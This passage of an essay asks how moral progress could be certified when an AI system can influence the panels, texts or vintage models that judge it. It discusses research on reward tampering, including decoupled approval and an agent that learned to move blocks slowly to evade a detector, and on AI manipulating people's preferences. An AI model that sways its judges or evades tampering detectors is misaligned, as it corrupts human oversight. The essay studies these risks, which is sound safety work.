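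David Sobel (1994) argued that one person can't know some facts about different lives at the same time. A fully informed judge would know about other ways of life, so she couldn't know what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never seen one. She could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before the next and remember them all at the end, but someone would have to decide how she should react to so many memories at once. Connie Rosati (1995) added that appreciating very different lives takes different personalities. A person altered enough to appreciate all of them may be so unlike you that it is unclear why you should care about her advice.

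Joe Carlsmith develops the problem furthest in his essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He criticises a view he had been inclined to accept, that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of idealisation. On this view, the output of the process is what makes things valuable, so there is no independent truth about value against which to check whether a process gets the right answers. Carlsmith considers three other ways of choosing a process.

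Suppose we idealise a person just by giving them all the information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the universe with tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human could understand. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the idealised version earnestly tells him this would be a terrible mistake. It is hard to tell whether the idealised version has seen something important or gone mad. There could also be several fully informed versions who want different things because they learned the same facts in a different order. And facts alone may not settle how to trade off two things that someone values for their own sake.

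The person could instead reflect in whatever way she now thinks best, but people are often torn about how to reflect, and some would choose a process that locks in their present beliefs. It also seems odd to exempt her opinions about method from criticism when all her other opinions are open to it. If a method of reflection led you to conclude that you should stop caring about your children, you might well decide that the method was flawed.

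The remaining option is to use the process that the idealised person would choose. This is circular, because we need the process to know who that person is. Some processes do produce a person who approves of them, but Carlsmith thinks this is far too easy to achieve. Anyone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you grateful for the brainwashing.

He also describes a version of the regress. However good the process, he can always imagine adding a further check, with more copies of himself thinking for longer about whether each step was a mistake. Those copies would need checking too. To escape the regress, he stops looking for a single authority and treats the various idealised selves as advisers, whom he can choose to trust to different degrees.

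Part of this argument doesn't apply to moral realists. If there are moral truths, an idealised judge's verdicts are evidence about them, and some ways of reflecting are better because they are more likely to reach the truth. But realists still have to decide which ways those are, and they can't check them against the moral truth directly. In practice they face much the same choice between procedures, although they can hope that one of them is right.

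### Letting one judge choose the next

A natural reply is that the first idealisation only has to be good enough to choose a better one. A drunk man is a poor judge of whether to sell his house, but he may be capable of deciding to sleep on it. Likewise, a modestly improved H could design a better process than we could, and the minds it produced could design the next. People in the 2012 discussion similarly said that the AI's starting principles have to be good enough at first and open to fundamental correction later.

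Christiano later moved in roughly this direction. In his revised version, people delegate along a chain to future people who live in the real world under an AI's protection, and who should ideally be very similar to the people who will actually exist. He preferred this partly because H's situation is so strange that she might reach conclusions quite different from ours, and partly because questions about ordinary people should be easier for an AI to answer. He acknowledged that this version also has a difficulty, since people who realise that an earlier step in the chain was a mistake may keep quiet because going back would mean that their own world never exists.

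The reply does weaken the demand for a perfect judge. Carlsmith separates defining an ideal standard from the practical problem of finding a process you would happily trust over your present self. The practical problem is easier, and it may be the only one that matters for certifying moral progress. He also thinks that idealised versions of himself would probably agree about some things, such as not spending their lives eating bricks, even if they disagreed about a lot.

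The reply needs a reason to think that errors shrink along the chain. Suppose each judge has a 99% chance of handing over to a successor who still cares about what matters, and nobody can undo a failure. After 100 handovers, the chance that all of them went well is about 37%. If later judges can spot and reverse earlier mistakes, the odds could be far better. But a successor's approval is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, since a judge with damaged values would probably choose a successor who shares them. Keeping some earlier judges available, with the power to stop the chain, would be safer, but they could also block real improvements that they don't understand.

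### A simulated panel

Suppose the government replaces its hundred citizens with simulations that researchers build from detailed records of each person. Every December the simulated members get the facts about the year, deliberate for a simulated century and return a score on the usual scale. No chatbot can talk to them, and they have no personal ties to the ministry.

Officials could repeat a simulated panel's deliberation 200 times, changing the order in which members read the evidence or who speaks first. This would be a large advantage over a real panel, whose members would remember the last discussion. If the scores all fell between 2 and 5, the year was probably an improvement by the panel's standards, though the size of the improvement would be uncertain. If they ran from −3 to 5, the verdict would depend on how the deliberation happened to go, and the government should decline to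 certify anything. Repeating the deliberation would also make part of Carlsmith's worry about the order of reflection measurable.

Repetition wouldn't correct a bias that affects every run. If the AI system had made the hundred members half a point more favourable to its policies before researchers recorded them, all 200 runs would start from that shift, and averaging the runs wouldn't remove it. The same goes for a slanted dossier or a flaw in the modelling software.

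The government could reduce the danger by recording the members and freezing the software before it switches the AI system on, but it would then have to leave the record and the software alone, which would be difficult. *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?* asks whether a surprising answer from a model built from brain scans is evidence that the model knows you better than you know yourself or a symptom of a bug. One commenter there would want decades of experience before trusting such a model over introspection.

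If the simulated panel returned −6 in a year that most ministers thought went well, the engineers would look for a bug, and in a program of that size they would probably find one. If it returned 6, they might not look. After several years of this, the simulated panel would tend to agree with the ministers, whose opinions the AI system can influence. The government could guard against this by deciding in advance how much to check each score, and by checking welcome scores as hard as unwelcome ones.

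## If the judge is a secluded group or a record of the past, who selects and interprets it?

Nobody has built a simulated panel of that kind, but some real judges would also be hard for an AI system to influence. A government could ask people who live away from AI, consult a text written before the system existed, or use a language model trained only on old writing. All three exist in some form, though nobody set them up to certify moral progress. Each needs other people to do four jobs.

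| Judge | Who frames the question | Who picks the judge | Who supplies the facts | Who applies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secluded panel | Officials who write its brief | Whoever draws and excuses members | Whoever compiles the dossier | Officials and engineers who turn the verdict into a score |
| Fixed text | Parties to a dispute, and courts that choose their cases | Whoever adopts the text and appoints its interpreters | Witnesses, lawyers and researchers | Courts, then police, schools and ministries |
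| Model trained on old text | Whoever writes the prompt | Developers who choose the cutoff date and the training texts | Past writers, and whoever describes the present in the prompt | Whoever selects and reads its answers |

### A panel away from AI

Courts sometimes sequester a jury, housing the jurors together and keeping news and visitors away. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's murder trial lived like this for almost nine months in 1995. Secluding a citizens' panel might even undo some earlier influence. The effect of a political chat fades over the following weeks, so it would help to seclude members well before they vote. Habits of thought that AI had built up over years probably wouldn't fade so quickly.

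A community that had never used AI would avoid that problem. In a rich country, an Old Order Amish settlement is about as close as a government could get. But Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen, so the settlement might not count longer schooling for girls as an improvement. Communities that avoid AI tend to do so because of wider convictions, so an official who chooses one as the judge is also choosing those convictions.

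Seclusion also does not limit the power of the people who run it. The judge in the Simpson trial dismissed ten jurors and replaced them with alternates. He may have been right every time, but each dismissal changed who would decide the case.

### Ten panels to choose from

Choosing a panel can achieve more than persuading one. Suppose 40% of the population approves of some change, and officials draw 25 people at random. The chance that at least 13 of them approve is

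P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(25−k), for k from 13 to 25

which comes to 0.154, or about 15%. Now suppose an official can draw ten such panels and convene whichever he likes. The chance that at least one has an approving majority is 1 − (1 − 0.154)^10, or about 81%. Nobody has influenced any panelist, and every panelist gives an honest opinion, yet a change that most people don't support now wins about four times in five.

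The official could choose among ten panels without announcing it. He might redraw because the first panel had too few young people, or try several recruitment quotas before settling on one. He would need some idea of how the candidates would vote, which he could get from a model that predicts people's opinions from their records. Poor predictions would bring the 81% down towards 15%.

A public lottery removes the choice of panel. Officials publish the list of eligible people, the size of the panel and the rule for replacing anyone who drops out. They then draw one panel in front of witnesses and accept the result. The chance of an approving majority goes back to 15%, which is still rather high for an official certificate, but the outcome now depends on luck. Increasing the panel to 100 members reduces the chance to under 2%, and even someone free to choose among ten panels of that size would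 find an approving majority only about 16% of the time.

The lottery protects little besides the draw itself. Suppose that 40% of the population approves of the change, and that 60% of those people would agree to serve, compared with 40% of everyone else. The volunteers then divide evenly, because 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.4, and a fair draw of 25 volunteers produces an approving majority half the time. If the AI system drafts the invitations, it might learn which wording attracts sympathetic members. It could also influence the list of eligible people, the question and the dossier without interfering with the draw.

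### The same words, read differently

A fixed text is easier to protect than a panel, whose members can be persuaded. If there are thousands of printed copies, nobody can alter the text unnoticed. A government could write down its best moral judgements before switching the AI system on, then measure later years against them.

Constitutions show how the interpretation of a fixed text might change. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1868 after the abolition of slavery, guarantees "the equal protection of the laws". In Plessy v. Ferguson in 1896, the Supreme Court decided that Louisiana could require separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. In Brown v. Board of Education in 1954, it decided under the same wording that states could not separate children in public schools by race.

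Who interprets a text matters more when the text is hard to amend. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Appointing judges is much easier, so people who want a different result have good reason to fight over appointments instead. In 2016 the Senate's Republican majority refused for more than nine months to consider President Obama's nominee for an empty seat on the Supreme Court.

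It also matters who carries out the ruling. Ten years after the Supreme Court's decision in Brown v. Board of Education, only about 1 or 2 percent of Black children in the South went to school with white children. Local officials had resisted, and the Court had set no firm deadline.

Originalists hold that judges should give the Constitution's words the meaning they had when the country adopted them. This narrows the interpreter's choice, but the historical evidence doesn't always settle what the words meant. The Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment in the 1860s also allowed segregated schools in Washington. An interpreter can treat this as evidence of what equality meant at the time, or as a failure to live up to it.

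More precise wording helps up to a point. The rule that a president must be at least 35 has caused very little dispute. But the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865, which also looks precise, bans slavery and involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime". Southern states went on to convict large numbers of Black men, often for petty offences, and lease them to private employers. A certifier who checked only compliance with the text could have approved this as consistent with abolition.

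Someone also has to decide what goes into an archive of earlier judgements and how much each item counts. An American archive from 1861 would contain Stephens's defence of slavery alongside speeches by Lincoln and Frederick Douglass, but almost nothing from most of the nearly four million people then enslaved. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, faced this problem when building a test of how well language models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. They began with a random selection of books and rejected well-known authors. They then deliberately added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. The resulting 187 texts are more diverse than a random selection would be, but they aren't a representative sample of what people wrote, let alone what they thought.

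### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

An archive contains no answer to a question that nobody asked at the time, but a language model trained on the archive can produce one. Researchers have recently built several such models, known as history or vintage language models. The largest described so far is talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the smaller TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describe models of pre-1918 Polish and of Classical Chinese. Historians have taken an interest too. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, describe a workshop they organised on the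 subject in Zurich.

The developers wanted to study historical language, or to see whether a model could predict events and inventions that its training texts didn't mention. Such a model would have one clear advantage as a judge, because no AI system wrote the old texts it was trained on. An auditor could also download talkie, repeat an official's question and compare the answers.

This only works if nothing recent has got into the training text. Levine and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, while Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. Both teams then measured how probable their models rated short descriptions of historical events. The models gave lower probabilities to events after the cutoff, as expected if the training text didn't cover them.

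Luo and colleagues also tested several models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The stricter version of the test required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The best-informed version of TypewriterLM passed for only 0.1% of events after 1913, but it also passed for only 6.2% of events before 1913, so its failures on later events are weak evidence that its training data didn't cover them. talkie passed for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and 0.0% of events after it. Yet Levine and colleagues report that talkie contains some information about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

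Some leaks come from ordinary cataloguing. Luo and colleagues relied on dates that sometimes gave the year a journal began, even for volumes printed much later. The Journal of the House of Representatives began in 1789, and one of its later volumes contains a passage about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This is probably why an early version of TypewriterLM could explain the Act.

A moral judge could still be a good one if it had picked up later facts, such as the existence of the United Nations. Later values would matter more, and they're harder to find. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that TypewriterLM may have absorbed social values from after 1913, and that detecting them would mean drawing out particular answers and judging them. Whoever judged those answers would need a view of what people believed in 1913, and that person's judgment would need checking too.

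Modern AI also helped train these models to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues started with old material such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by Anthropic, rate talkie's replies, and trained talkie towards higher ratings. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and another Claude model. After the rating stage, a smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered or bulleted lists, much as modern chatbots do.

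Claude rated talkie on how well it followed instructions, so this doesn't show that Claude changed talkie's moral views. But if the AI system being judged did the rating, it would be helping to train its own judge. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as the raters in future. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They allowed training answers to contain only words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of common function words. Even so, a modern model wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, which people then reviewed, and another modern model helped choose which examples to keep.

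### Asking 1930 for a moral verdict

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) did ask talkie for moral verdicts, but to study living people, not to certify anything. Their account is unusually detailed, so readers can follow a verdict from the question to its effect.

The researchers began with several hundred old survey questions and chose twelve, on subjects including contraception, capital punishment and married women's paid work. They turned each into an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. One began "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", but talkie completed it as if it were about childbirth, so they added the word "deliberately".

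Yakura and colleagues then collected 25 varied answers to each question, plus one without random variation, and picked a single answer to represent the model. On euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, talkie's answers included both approval and disapproval. This raises the same problem as choosing among ten panels. If a model approves of something in 40% of its answers, 25 answers will almost certainly include both views, and whoever picks one can report the view they prefer. The researchers guarded against this by first requiring answers to meet basic standards such as coherence, then favouring the view that talkie gave most often.

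The researchers also compared talkie's verdicts with the earliest polls they could find, and most respondents agreed with talkie on five of eight questions. They acknowledge that this comparison can't establish what people believed in 1930, because polling of this kind only began in 1935, after talkie's cutoff, and one of the polls dates from 1969.

People in 1930 also disagreed with one another. In one test question, Underwood and colleagues ask how far the British politician Thomas Macaulay was responsible for Western education in India. A colonial commission credited Macaulay in 1882, while an Indian nationalist historian credited Indians themselves in 1922. An official who asks a model to answer "as people did then" still has to say which people. Underwood and colleagues found that none of the models they tested represented the past in a fully persuasive way. They too relied on modern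 AI to judge the content of the answers, although six people also ranked pairs of answers as a check.

In the last part of the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 adults in Britain and the United States tried to predict the verdicts of either talkie or a modern model, GPT-5.5. They also chatted with that model and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who dealt with talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who dealt with GPT-5.5. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group.

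A judge sealed off from the present can still change what living people think about moral progress. The choice of questions may have contributed to the change in this experiment. talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions, which included interracial marriage and same-sex relations. Questions about looking after elderly neighbours might have made 1930 look better. An official who wanted this year to score well could ask only about matters on which the past now looks bad. The experiment measured opinions only minutes after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long the change would last. Participants also knew which model was the historical one, so it doesn't show that the 1930 cutoff alone caused the change.

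### What a sealed judge can't learn

Yakura and colleagues recorded talkie describing marriage between a man and a woman of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". A certifier who relied on this judge would probably not count the 1967 end of America's remaining bans on interracial marriage as progress.

*Wieszcz-XIX* reports something similar from its Polish models. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, the smaller of two models produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and the larger produced an imitation demographic analysis with invented figures. Given a neutral opening from a news report, the larger model produced a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. The developers argue that suppressing the prejudice would make the models less useful for historical research. The choice is harder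 for someone using such a model as a moral judge. With the prejudices left in, its verdicts would go against real improvements. But to remove them, he would have to decide which of its beliefs are prejudices, and many of the verdicts would then be his own.

Even an unprejudiced judge needs new information. A British panel secluded in 1807 would never have learned that banning the slave trade did not bring the better plantation conditions abolitionists had hoped for. Missing ideas may be worse than missing facts, because the judge can't ask about an idea it has never encountered. Until 1991, the law in England generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. A judge formed by the mainstream writing of 1930 might not understand why that law was changed.

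### Letting information in

The sensible response is to let new information in through a controlled channel. The citizens' panel could accept only written evidence, with equal space for each side and time for rebuttals. A clerk would publish a log of every document submitted, including those she refused. Members would then learn about the year's events without talking to the AI system, and outsiders could check what the panel had read.

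This is much better than complete isolation, but it gives power to whoever runs the channel. The clerk decides which documents are relevant, and someone above her decides who counts as a side. If both sides use the same AI system to research and write their evidence, giving them equal space doesn't make them independent, because the system can cause the same errors in both.

Developers of vintage models already face a version of this trade-off when they convert scanned pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription was more accurate but tended to insert modern facts into old documents. Older software avoided this but made many more mistakes. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on the older software's raw output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The developers accepted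 the lower performance to keep modern facts out, and they are now building their own transcription system.

A mechanical rule can take discretion away from the clerk. For example, Luo and colleagues used a program to reject any answer with unapproved words, and anyone with the source texts can run the check again. But the program tests only vocabulary, and a writer can express a new value or a false claim entirely in old words. A rule that could catch this would have to assess meaning, which again requires judgement.

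Whether to open the channel depends partly on which kind of mistake does more harm. Suppose the right verdict on each of ten reforms depends on evidence that appeared after the panel went into seclusion. A sealed panel that guesses will get about five right. If the clerk admits the evidence but somebody has slanted it in two cases, the panel might get eight right. That is clearly better on average, but both slanted cases might favour the AI system, whereas the sealed panel's mistakes would fall in both directions and partly cancel out in its score. The system would also gain by slanting a third case.

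Members could reduce the clerk's power by sending out their own questions and choosing which experts answer them. But they could only ask about things they had already thought of, so they would still depend on the clerk to let in anything else.

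## Can an AI be kept from influencing its judges, and which influence counts as corruption?

Seclusion, lotteries and evidence clerks all keep an AI system away from its judge. Engineers could instead leave the judge exposed to the system but train it so that it gains nothing by swaying her. This would target premise 2 of the regress, that an AI system gains whenever the verdict moves in its favour. A system with nothing to gain from the panel's opinions might still change them, but it would have no reason to look for ways to change them.

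### Rewarding only one route to a high score

The citizens' panel can be drawn as a diagram of four points, with arrows showing which affects which. A is the system's action, such as recommending a policy. S is the state of society, Z is the panel's state of mind, and R is the panel's score, which is also the system's reward. The action can affect the score through society (A to S to R), when the policy changes society and the panel scores the result. It can also affect the score through the panel's state of mind (A to Z to R), when the policy or the arguments for it change how the panel thinks. An arrow also runs from S to Z, because people's views change as their society does.

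Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system only on effects that don't pass through Z. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs might be an example. For the panel, a path-specific objective would work like this:

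1. The engineers choose a default action, such as recommending nothing this year.
2. They estimate what the panel would think in December if the system took the default action.
3. They predict what society would be like if the system took the action it is considering.
4. They reward the system with the score that the default panel would give to that society.

Suppose a prison reform would improve society by 2 points without changing the panel's outlook, while a series of cheerful documentaries would not improve society but would make the panel rate it 4 points higher. An ordinary system would pick the documentaries. Under the path-specific objective, the documentaries score 0 and the reform still scores 2.

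Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate this with a small simulated world in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. An agent whose reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path takes the long one. But if it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path. Similarly, a system that accidentally swayed the panel in March might be free to exploit that influence from April.

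Removing the incentive also doesn't remove the influence. In a second simulation, which recommended articles to users, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part of the world to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since these beliefs already withstand pressure from many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

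The engineers also have to estimate the default panel's opinions, and nobody can check the estimate by running the same year twice. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy that people trust, using a rule for how opinions normally change, or freezing opinions as they are. With any of these methods, the weak point becomes whoever models the panel.

### Asking about an action the system didn't take

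Decoupled approval keeps the real judge but changes what she is asked. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that makes two separate random draws from the actions it is inclined to choose. It carries out one and asks the judge how much she approves of the other. The engineers then use her answer to make the action she was asked about more or less likely in future.

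Suppose the system can either reform prisons or lobby the panel. The panel's honest approval is 2 for reform and −1 for lobbying, but lobbying makes the panel add 5 points to any answer it gives. Under ordinary training, reform scores 2 and lobbying scores 4, so the system learns to lobby. Now suppose the system separately draws the action it takes and the action it asks the panel about, each with even odds. The panel gives reform 7 if the system has just lobbied and 2 otherwise, an average of 4.5. It gives lobbying 4 or −1, an average of 1.5. The 3-point gap between these averages equals the gap in honest approval, so the system learns to prefer reform.

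Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The researchers counted tampering whenever the feedback an agent received differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount. Ordinary training led to tampering in 78% of episodes. Two versions of decoupled approval reduced this to 6% and 12%. An agent whose feedback bypassed the blocks also registered 6%, so the two versions left little tampering to remove.

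They also trained a detector to spot tampering and penalised the agent when it fired. The detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, firing in 98% of episodes. But an agent that trained against it eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes, often without setting the detector off. This is a small-scale example of what could happen to an auditor whose approval becomes part of the system's reward.

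Decoupling also has a weakness, because its proof assumes that tampering raises the answers to all questions equally. Suppose lobbying instead adds 5 points only to the panel's opinion of lobbying. The average answer about lobbying is then −1 + 5p, where p is how often the system lobbies. Reform stays at 2, so lobbying scores higher than reform once p exceeds 0.6. The researchers call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and say that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It is certainly too strong for political persuasion, where a campaign for a policy mostly raises support for that policy.

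The judge must also evaluate something that never happened, so she has to rely on a forecast, which could be as wrong as the abolitionists' forecast of 1807.

### Whose preferences count?

The apple experiment had a definite right answer because the researchers knew both the true feedback and the altered feedback. With a person's opinions, there is no uninfluenced version to compare against. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an AI system should aim for when the preferences it serves can change, and when the system itself can change them.

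They start from the standard model of an AI agent, a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action a in a state s, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). They add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another. The agent's actions can also change θ. To add up rewards over time, someone must decide which θ to use at each step.

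In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates each exposure at −100, but would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it loses 100 points in the first round and gains 100 in every later one, so its best policy over three or more rounds is to convert him. Using Bob's starting preferences throughout would prevent this. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers recorded his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would draw him back in if he drifted away.

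Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Which preferences judge the outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to change them, as with Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | It can pay to manipulate the person even in a single step |
| Those the person starts with | The system may lock them in |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The system can't help the person improve on them |
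| Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Those at the next step only | Clickbait can still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often the system can only do nothing |

The last objective is one of the paper's own proposals. A policy π counts as unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ the person could reach, where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Among these policies, the system picks one that can't be improved on for one θ without doing worse for another. This allows influence only if every version of the person would welcome it, or at least not mind. Bob's two versions disagree about conspiracy theories, so the system has to leave him alone.

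Each of the eight objectives either risks influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system is often useless. The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that the objectives can fail but not how often they would. They also assume that designers know everyone's preferences and how these change, which is much more than real designers would know. Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences change.

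They also observe that people may not be able to tell from the numbers alone which influence is bad. If the conspiracy theories were abolitionist pamphlets and Bob were a slave trader, the same numbers would describe a man who resents the pamphlets at first and is later glad he read them. Most people would then want the system to give him the pamphlets.

### Choosing the baseline

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes giving people more say by limiting a system according to their meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their own preferences may change. These limits could cap how far a system may shift people's beliefs, or forbid it from pitting their short-term wants against their longer-term values. The proposal addresses a limitation that Carroll and colleagues had named in their own model, the lack of explicit meta-preferences. But Bob's meta-preferences would probably change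 along with the rest of him, and the engineers would still have to decide when to ask him.

A slow change is especially hard to catch this way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which using a system gradually turns its objectives into the user's own wishes. If the engineers reset the baseline every January, each year's change might fall within the permitted limit, but ten years of such changes could leave the user with wishes she would never have agreed to adopt.

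Even asking people what they think can change their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to express preferences in the form that a learning algorithm expects, or reworded the question. Both brought the learned reward closer to what people were supposed to be judging, although the effect of rewording varied. The researchers meant to influence the judges, and by their own standard this improved the judgments. The engineers therefore can't record a panel's "uninfluenced" opinions, because they have to choose a question and that choice influences the panel a little.

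Parties other than the AI system also have an interest in the baseline. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that people often supply political slogans when they state their values in free text, which opens the process to lobbying. An interest group that couldn't influence the panel in December might try to get its slogan into the record in January.

Suppose 30% of the panel now wants to ban insect farming, up from 20% last December. The figure would have been 22% if the trend from before AI had continued, and a simulation of this year without the government's system puts it at 25%. Depending on the baseline, the system has shifted opinion by 10, 8 or 5 points. All three are legitimate answers to different questions, and an official has to decide which to use.

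None of these baselines is free from bad influence. Without the AI system, newspapers and insect-feed companies would still have tried to sway the panel. A difference from the baseline isn't necessarily bad, either. John Newton's horror at the slave trade came partly from a campaign, and his change of heart would count as a distortion if measured against a baseline without that campaign. Certification depends on whether the judge has been corrupted, meaning that influence changed her verdicts without giving her a good reason to change them.

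### An argument about insects

Suppose Ruth, a panel member, supports a plan to farm flies for animal feed. After a month of conversations with the AI system, she believes that insect suffering matters morally and votes against the plan. To decide whether the system corrupted her judgement or helped her see something she had missed, an auditor could check whether it told her anything false, whether its influence bypassed her reason, whether she consented to that influence, or whether she rejects the change on later reflection.

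Falsehood is the easiest of these to check. If the system told Ruth that bumblebees will roll small balls around for no reward, that is true, because researchers have seen it. If it told her that scientists agree insects feel pain, that is false. Checking such claims takes a transcript and published research, and little moral judgement. But the system could mislead her with true statements alone, by mentioning every study that suggests insects feel pain and none that suggests they don't. Checking facts also can't settle the moral step in the argument, that pain matters equally in a fly and a dog. Whether someone thinks Ruth was deceived will depend on whether they accept that step.

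Flattery, exhaustion and endless repetition all bypass reason. If the system praised Ruth as unusually compassionate whenever she softened towards flies, she has some cause for complaint. It is less clear that she has any if it showed her a close-up film of larvae dying in hot water. In 1788 British abolitionists published a diagram of the slave ship Brookes, showing people packed side by side below deck. They meant it to shock, and it also helped people grasp what the trade involved. An auditor who ruled out every appeal to feeling would rule out much of the moral persuasion people now admire. Deference is also hard to classify. Experiments have found that people follow a chatbot's moral advice even when its reasons add nothing, and whether that bypasses reason depends on whether the adviser deserves trust.

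Consent looks more promising, because Ruth can say what she agreed to. If she asked the system for information about animal feed, not knowing that it was trying to change her mind or would gain from her vote, she would be right to feel used. However, few people agree in advance to have their moral views changed, and they can hardly agree to an argument they haven't heard. Slave owners never consented to the abolitionist campaign. Consent doesn't excuse deception either, since Ruth might have welcomed a debate and then been lied to. A narrower rule may work better, requiring the system to disclose what it is trying to achieve and what it stands to gain, and to stop when she asks.

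Ruth could reconsider her view after six months away from the system, with a full transcript and the best arguments on the other side. If she then says that she got carried away, this is fairly good evidence that something went wrong, though not conclusive, as she may have taken a job at a fly farm and found her new concern inconvenient. If she still agrees with the system, this is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, because a successfully corrupted judge would generally agree too. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily, and it soothes her worries about her health until she is happy eating badly and endorses the result. One could appeal to what a better-informed Ruth would think, but this again raises the problem of who defines her.

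All four tests are better at finding corruption than at ruling it out. Checking first for falsehood and undisclosed interests makes sense, because people who disagree about insects can still agree about those. A clear failure there would justify setting Ruth's vote aside, or at least asking her to think again. If her case passes, the auditor knows only that the system used none of the cruder methods. He still needs a view about insects to say that its argument gave her a good reason.

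### Christiano and Dai on deliberation

Paul Christiano, who proposed the simulated judge H, took up the wider problem in a 2021 essay on decoupling deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, including by talking to one another, and "competition" to mean things like making money, campaigning and fighting wars. He wants people's conclusions to depend as little as possible on who is winning. AI systems could help by competing on people's behalf and shielding them from the results while they take their time to think.

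Christiano acknowledges that persuasion is hard to classify as corrupting or not. People need others' arguments to think well, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate. They could deliberate separately for a long time or agree to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, but he expects the outcome to be messy and wishes he had a better answer.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about AI and philosophy, raised a different worry in the comments, that deliberation may have got this far only because of competition. He argued that present standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich. Without that pressure, standards might slip or drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano, who had called competition an important check on deliberation,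 replied that he saw little evidence for widespread, permanent backsliding. Dai answered that he wasn't claiming direct evidence of permanence, but pointed to what he saw as severe backsliding already, including people close to him who couldn't be talked out of false beliefs about a stolen election.

Dai also asked what fraction of the future's total potential value people will lose by deliberating badly, for example by falling for bad ideas and then asking their AI systems to lock those ideas in. His answer was easily more than 50%. Christiano guessed that people would lose 10% to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little to reduce most of the hard ones.

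Both figures are guesses. The two men seem to disagree mainly about whether people usually recover from bad ideas. Dai asked why Christiano was so confident that nearly everyone would eventually "snap out of" them. Christiano worried most that people might gain the power to make a mistake permanent before they noticed it, and he favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI could make possible. Even on his lower estimate, he considered bad deliberation about as important as making AI systems do what their users intend, and thought it received a tenth to a hundredth as much investment.

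### Can a defender spot manipulation?

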